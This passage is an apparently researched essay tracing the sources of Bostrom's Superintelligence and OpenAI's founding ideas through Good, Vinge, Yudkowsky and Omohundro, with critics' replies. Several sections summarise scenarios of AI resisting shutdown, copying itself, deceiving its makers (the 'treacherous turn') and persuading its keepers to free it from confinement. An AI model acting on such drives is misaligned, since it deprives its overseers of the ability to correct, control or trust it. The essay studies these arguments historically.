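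Suppose OpenAI is 24 months from AGI, a careful rival is 22 months away and a careless one is 30 months away. The careful rival would lose its two-month lead if it took the six months that Bostrom imagined for installing controls. If OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing and help, the lead would grow to eight months, which is enough time to install them.

The Charter's reasoning is the same as Bostrom's, and Bostrom had listed pledges of collaboration among the steps that could make a race less dangerous. So the Charter brought back part of an idea that the founders had dropped in 2015. But Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin early, before anyone knew who would gain by working alone, and OpenAI's promise applies only near the end. OpenAI alone would judge whether another project shared its values. In 2016 Musk had thought DeepMind's victory would be terrible news, so DeepMind, the obvious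 candidate, might well have failed that test. The promise also has no effect if the leading project is careless or if OpenAI is itself in the lead. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's preference for speeding up safety work over other AI work.

OpenAI has since moved away from its promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported that the five new principles Altman published in April 2026 no longer include this commitment, although the Charter was still on the company's website that August. According to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, OpenAI instead expects periods when it must work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment or safety problems before it goes any further. This is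 vaguer than the Charter, with no trigger and no promise to stop competing. But it doesn't depend on somebody else being ahead, and Bostrom had asked for the safety problem to be solved before proceeding.

The founders' fear of concentrated power has lasted better than their policy on code. In the same month Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. But he mainly meant giving people access to OpenAI's systems. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that he presented a choice between a few powerful companies and the public while leaving out the possibility of many competing providers, which allows OpenAI to stay at the centre and still describe itself as a force for decentralisation. Keeping the code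 private answers much of Alexander's objection, but it also removes the protection against monopoly that Altman had described to Levy.

Altman and Brockman came closer to Bostrom on one point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. They wrote that keeping people in control was a reason both to go on building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", a limit the 2015 announcement did not include. They still relied on commercial competition to prevent a concentration of power.

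## Earlier sources of the book's arguments in California and elsewhere

Bostrom built much of *Superintelligence* from arguments that other people had already made. Several of those people lived in California, and writers on both sides of the Atlantic had read, published and invited one another for years. By 2014 two wealthy technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, had also taken up the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute.

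### The intelligence explosion

People have worried about machines surpassing their makers for as long as there have been computers. Khatchadourian quoted Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In the passages quoted, neither man explained how a machine would get from human ability to something far beyond it.

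I. J. Good supplied that step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which gives his addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire. The oldest of the main arguments in *Superintelligence* was therefore published from an Oxford address about fifty years before the book. But Good had first tried it out at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962. The rest of his note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, mentions a talk to American engineers in January 1963, a first draft that April and a revision in May 1964.

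Good drew nearly the opposite lesson from Bostrom's, beginning with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He addressed the control problem in a single clause, writing that such a machine would be the last invention anyone need make if it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention*, which Musk recommended in 2014, that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who knew Good, told Khatchadourian that Good called many of his ideas "partly baked", and that people outside the field were now studying this one like a Bible.

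The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge emphasized the danger in Good's argument. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called a January 1983 piece for Omni magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". While at San Diego State University, he presented the full version at a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He thought Good had captured the runaway process but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits, and that human extinction was one possible result.

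Vinge also explained why the obvious precautions would fail. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines and using only their answers. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the keepers would give the prisoner

1,000,000 minutes ≈ 1.9 years

in which to compose "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free. Building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. Laws against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

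Vinge's essay contains Bostrom's doubts about isolated computers and the basic shape of his race, two decades before the book. It also contains the assumption behind Altman's email of May 2015, in which he told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI. Altman could have picked this up without Vinge or Bostrom, since people who discussed the singularity had commonly assumed it for twenty years. Vinge also preferred a remedy that Musk and Altman later favoured, which was to put more research into joining people to computers. He thought building on human minds might be easier and safer than starting from nothing.

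Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, reprinted its opening. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as clever as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

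2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

by which point speed has become infinite on paper. This is much steeper than the simplest case of Bostrom's formula, in which growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Yudkowsky got the extra steepness by assuming that each doubling needs the same amount of work however many have gone before. Bostrom's recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the next improvement, is a name for the quantity that Yudkowsky had held fixed without discussing it.

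Yudkowsky's numbers gave 2021 as the date, and he added that he would "like to do it sooner". He later disowned parts of the essay.

### What a machine would want

Vinge described a runaway machine but had no theory of its goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both came out of the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, did most of the work on that question. Yudkowsky was the first of the two to write about it at length, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The Singularity Institute was still in Atlanta that year and moved to Silicon Valley in 2005.

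In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that people are selfish and resentful because evolution made them so, and that a machine would have such motives only if somebody put them there. He meant this partly as reassurance, since a machine without them would not rebel out of wounded pride. Over the next few years he came to emphasise that a machine would have no built-in kindness either. Goertzel, who builds AI systems and dealt with Yudkowsky in this period, remembered him as more excited than frightened at first, and hoping to solve the problem himself before anyone built an unreliable machine. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Bostrom's book discusses this idea at length as a way of choosing a machine's goals.

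Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI described the paperclip machine, including its resistance to anyone who tried to change its goal. The example contained most of the orthogonality thesis and a good part of instrumental convergence, eleven years before the book. The paper also cited Yudkowsky. The two men were reading each other closely by then, and publication dates can't show which of them came up with which ideas in conversation.

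Yudkowsky's best-known early statement of his position is a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He described a machine that learns to make people smile. While it is weak, it pleases its makers. Once it is strong enough, it fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, because that satisfies its goal better than happy people do. Yudkowsky pointed out that this kind of mistake is especially dangerous because the system seems to work until its circumstances change. Bostrom's treacherous turn covers the same case, and *Superintelligence* has its own version of the smiling example, in which the machine paralyses people's faces into smiles.

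This chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky was also one of the two main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog that FHI sponsored. Much of what people now consider the Berkeley view therefore first reached readers with Oxford's help.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in Palo Alto, presented *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference in Memphis in 2008. He argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of people's safety, all in order to play better chess. He thought that advanced systems would also try to improve themselves and protect their goals from change.

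Four of Bostrom's five instrumental goals are in Omohundro's paper, in slightly different words, and the fifth, better technology, follows easily from the rest. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom cited Omohundro, stated the claim more cautiously, and gave both it and the orthogonality thesis their current names. That December, FHI brought Omohundro to Oxford to give a keynote at a conference that Goertzel had organised with Bostrom. Self-Aware Systems' *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* calls it the first conference on the impacts and risks of AGI.

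### What was new in 2014

| Argument | Early clear statement | Where its author worked | What Bostrom had added by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Oxford, after talks in the United States | The ratio of effort to recalcitrance |
| Confinement will fail | Vinge, 1993 | San Diego | A systematic list of ways to limit a machine |
| Careless competitors win | Vinge, 1993 | San Diego | A mathematical model, with FHI colleagues |
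| Intelligence doesn't bring human goals | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Atlanta | The paperclip example (2003), a name and a defence (2012) |
| Most goals make the same means useful | Omohundro, 2008 | Palo Alto | A name, a longer list and conditions (2012) |
| Good behaviour may end with weakness | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Silicon Valley | The name "treacherous turn" and the case of deliberate deceit |
| One agency may end up in charge | Bostrom, 2006 | Oxford | The link between a fast takeoff and a single winner |

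The table shows published statements. People had discussed most of these ideas earlier on mailing lists, probably including deceit by a weak machine.

In a section of his review headed "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky", Goertzel wrote that Yudkowsky had already stated every one of the book's big ideas. He called this a mild oversimplification and acknowledged that Bostrom had contributed many detailed ideas and far more rigour. He compared the book with a 2010 paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers turned the case for a singularity, familiar from Vinge and Kurzweil, into a careful argument.

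Goertzel was well placed to judge, because he knew both men and had read them for years. He also had a reason to treat them as one school, because his 2010 attack on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" would then apply to Bostrom too. His main objection was that the institute's staff slid from the claim that powerful machines *might* be indifferent to people to the claim that they very probably would be. He agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about us, but argued that engineers build and teach minds rather than pick them at random. He thought Bostrom was more careful in his wording but made the same slide through hints, such as the chapter title "Is the default outcome doom?"

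A criticism from 2010 fits Bostrom's 2014 book so well that it is good evidence the book shares an argument with the criticism's original target. Goertzel also had an objection to Omohundro that he thought applied equally to Bostrom. An AI willing to build any successor that is likely to win has more designs to choose from than an AI that builds only successors sharing its goals. It should therefore do better in a struggle among machines, and machines that guard their goals might lose. Bostrom considered such cases, but Goertzel thought he passed over them too quickly.

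Still, Goertzel's judgement goes too far in one respect. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, where he also set out the principle of differential technological development. He also originated the concept of the singleton. These ideas concern what society should do and why it matters, while Goertzel's comparison is mostly about how machines would behave. The 2014 book is most original in its attempt to treat the control problem and the political problem together. Bostrom began it with a fable in which sparrows go looking for an owl's egg to raise as a helper before working out how to tame an owl.

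Bostrom cited Yudkowsky for the observation that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, which is part of the book's case that a machine could pass quickly through the human range. In his acknowledgements he thanked several dozen people for discussions, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, Tallinn, Tegmark, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Elon Musk. If Musk's name was there from the first printing, the two men had talked before the book came out, and Musk already knew Bostrom when he recommended the book in his August 2014 tweet. Bostrom doesn't say in the acknowledgements when they talked or who did more of the persuading.

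### Thiel, DeepMind and Tallinn

Thiel had co-founded PayPal, where Musk was a colleague and for a time a rival. In 2006 he offered to match other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, and he gave it more than $1 million over the following years. He also supported the Singularity Summit, a public conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run and that first met at Stanford in May 2006. Speakers there included Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Steve Jurvetson, the investor who would joke with Musk about the *Terminator* films in 2014. Bostrom was therefore explaining his ideas to Silicon Valley investors in person eight years before *Superintelligence*.

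DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the same circle. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, had won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch. He and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, around the time Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis later met Musk through Thiel as well.

That chain bypasses Oxford, but its origins weren't only in California. DeepMind was a London company, and Legg had come to the subject through a laboratory in Switzerland and earlier work with Goertzel in New York. Thiel funded both an institute that warned about superintelligent machines and a company that hoped to build them. He may have thought that careful people should build them first, or he may simply have found both projects interesting.

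Tallinn's case is the clearest example of ideas going from California to England. An Estonian programmer who had grown rich from Skype, he read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, went to meet him in California, and became a donor to the Singularity Institute and an investor in DeepMind. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, who was about to become a professor of philosophy at Cambridge. Price later wrote in The New York Times that Tallinn had told him he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. In 2012 the two of them and the astronomer Martin Rees founded CSER. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* begins its account with Good's paper, which it mistakenly places in New Scientist.

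Tallinn, who had got his concern from Yudkowsky, then helped to found FLI and paid for its Puerto Rico conference. So when Bostrom's argument reached Musk through an institution rather than the book, the institution was usually one that Tallinn had helped to create.

### Oxford as source, Oxford as sponsor

The best argument that the founders got these ideas from Oxford starts with Musk, who couldn't explain the danger in June 2014, before the book came out, but could by October. Altman could have credited MIRI, whose director read his drafts, but he sent readers to Bostrom. The founders' public language about policy is also closer to Bostrom's than to Yudkowsky's. "Existential" risk was Bostrom's term, and the promise to benefit humanity as a whole resembles a principle he had urged since 2003, while Yudkowsky in his early years hoped that a small group would build the friendly machine itself.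 On this view, it matters little who first had each idea, because the founders learned the argument from Bostrom's book, which set it out in order.

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* weakens this case. Barrat had interviewed both Yudkowsky and Omohundro for the book, and Musk recommended it within days of recommending Bostrom's. Musk could have learned from Barrat every step that he described in October.

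The ideas had circulated for years without academic standing, which supports the view that Oxford's main contribution was to provide it. Yudkowsky's essays had been free online for more than a decade. Thiel and Tallinn, who liked unfashionable ideas, took them seriously, but most AI researchers did not. In 2009 Horvitz, then president of the field's main professional association, convened researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's long-term future. Khatchadourian reported that most were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and that some thought transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the meeting, described the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Six years later Selman shared a session with Bostrom and Musk in Puerto Rico, and prominent researchers signed FLI's letter.

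Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that academics avoided it because they didn't want to be confused with such people. In 2014, an Oxford professor published by a university press could get Bill Gates or a newspaper to listen to arguments they would have ignored from a self-taught writer in Berkeley.

But deep learning also began to work in the years between Asilomar and Puerto Rico. In 2013 DeepMind published a paper on a program that taught itself to play Atari games, and weeks later Google bought the company. Stuart Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly every colleague he spoke to had seen progress they didn't expect. Researchers might have grown more worried even if Bostrom had not written *Superintelligence*, and a founder who recommended the book in 2014 might have dismissed it in 2009.

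The founders may also have taken from this literature only what suited them. Nothing in it obliges anyone to build a laboratory, but parts of it can seem to. Good thought human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early, Vinge thought a ban would merely hand it to someone else, and the young Yudkowsky wanted it as soon as possible. Bostrom himself had written in the 1990s that people would probably build superior machines even if nobody could guarantee their safety. An entrepreneur who wanted to build AI could combine these views with the warning about its dangers and conclude that he ought to build it before somebody worse did. Altman's first email to Musk makes almost exactly that argument. The founders set aside the parts that would have delayed them, above all the advice to solve the control problem first.

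This explanation fits OpenAI much better than the other cases. Musk's $10 million paid for other people's research and did not give him a company. Altman called for regulation before he had a laboratory. Tallinn, who had as much money and had read the same work, invested in DeepMind but put much of his effort into safety institutes.

### Cegłowski, O'Sullivan and the replies

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the best-known version of the argument that superintelligence appeals to rich technologists because it flatters them. In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk at a conference in Zagreb, Cegłowski (2016) said that Bostrom had drawn together an "alarmist view of AI" that a group of Silicon Valley investors found persuasive.

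Some of his objections concern the argument itself. He doubted that an AI could repeatedly improve itself, because its abilities might be as entangled as those of a human brain. He couldn't, for example, find the part of his own brain that is good at brain surgery, operate on it and repeat until he was the world's best surgeon. He also argued that intelligence need not bring ambition, since his cleverest roommate had done nothing but play video games, and that it doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a reluctant cat into a carrier.

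Cegłowski's other objections concern what the belief does to people. He called it a religion for atheists, who imagine building a god instead of worshipping one. Bostrom had listed six abilities that a machine would need in order to take over the world, and Cegłowski thought that believers in Silicon Valley were working through the list themselves, with Altman as his favourite example. But he also suspected that the believers had shaped the idea. He compared them to children in a tent who frighten themselves with their own shadows, since they imagine that a superior mind would behave as they would like to. If that is right, Bostrom's machine plans, gathers resources and removes its rivals as a founder might because the people who imagined it were much like founders.

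Matthew Gray replied for MIRI in January 2017. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray 2017) follows the order of the talk and answers the arguments about machines separately from those about the people who believe in them. This separation matters because a claim can be true even if unpleasant people find it convenient. Most of Cegłowski's jokes do not refute Bostrom's argument. The example of the lazy roommate shows that some clever minds want little, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for that, and his argument requires only one capable machine with an ambitious goal. The surgery objection is stronger because, like Hanson's, it questions whether there is any single thing for a machine to improve.

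The shadow theory has a problem with dates if it is read as history. Good was a statistician, Wiener a mathematician, and Vinge a university teacher who wrote novels. None of them ran a start-up, yet all three had already written about machines escaping human control. Musk was trying to settle Mars, and Altman to build companies, long before either could have read Bostrom's list. Cegłowski showed that the believers resembled the machine, but not that either had shaped the other. He also complained that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was nearly true in 2016, but researchers have since tested working AI systems for deception. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended his talk in June 2026.

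James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focused on power, whereas Cegłowski had focused on religion. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan argued that the story of a dangerous superintelligence has little to do with scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power". He wrote that Altman and Musk look like humanity's reluctant guardians because they warn of catastrophe while racing to build superintelligence. Meanwhile, he argued, the public pays less attention to warehouse workers under automated surveillance and people whom automated weapons already target.

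O'Sullivan's argument is weak as an account of where the idea began. Yudkowsky had no degree and Bostrom's early readers were mostly other transhumanists, so for decades the idea had almost no reach among powerful people. O'Sullivan himself traced it to science fiction, and the two lines of descent meet in Good, whom Stanley Kubrick consulted for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The argument is much stronger as an account of why the idea prospered once powerful people had adopted it. A founder who says his product might end the world also implies that it is the most important product in the world and that he should be the one to make it.

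O'Sullivan added that the guardian's role conveniently requires huge investment and very little regulation. The investment came, but his own examples partly contradict his point about regulation. The American executive order of 2023 placed its heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models, such as Altman's and Musk's companies. He could fairly answer that reporting rules for future systems are a small burden on those companies and do nothing for the warehouse worker.
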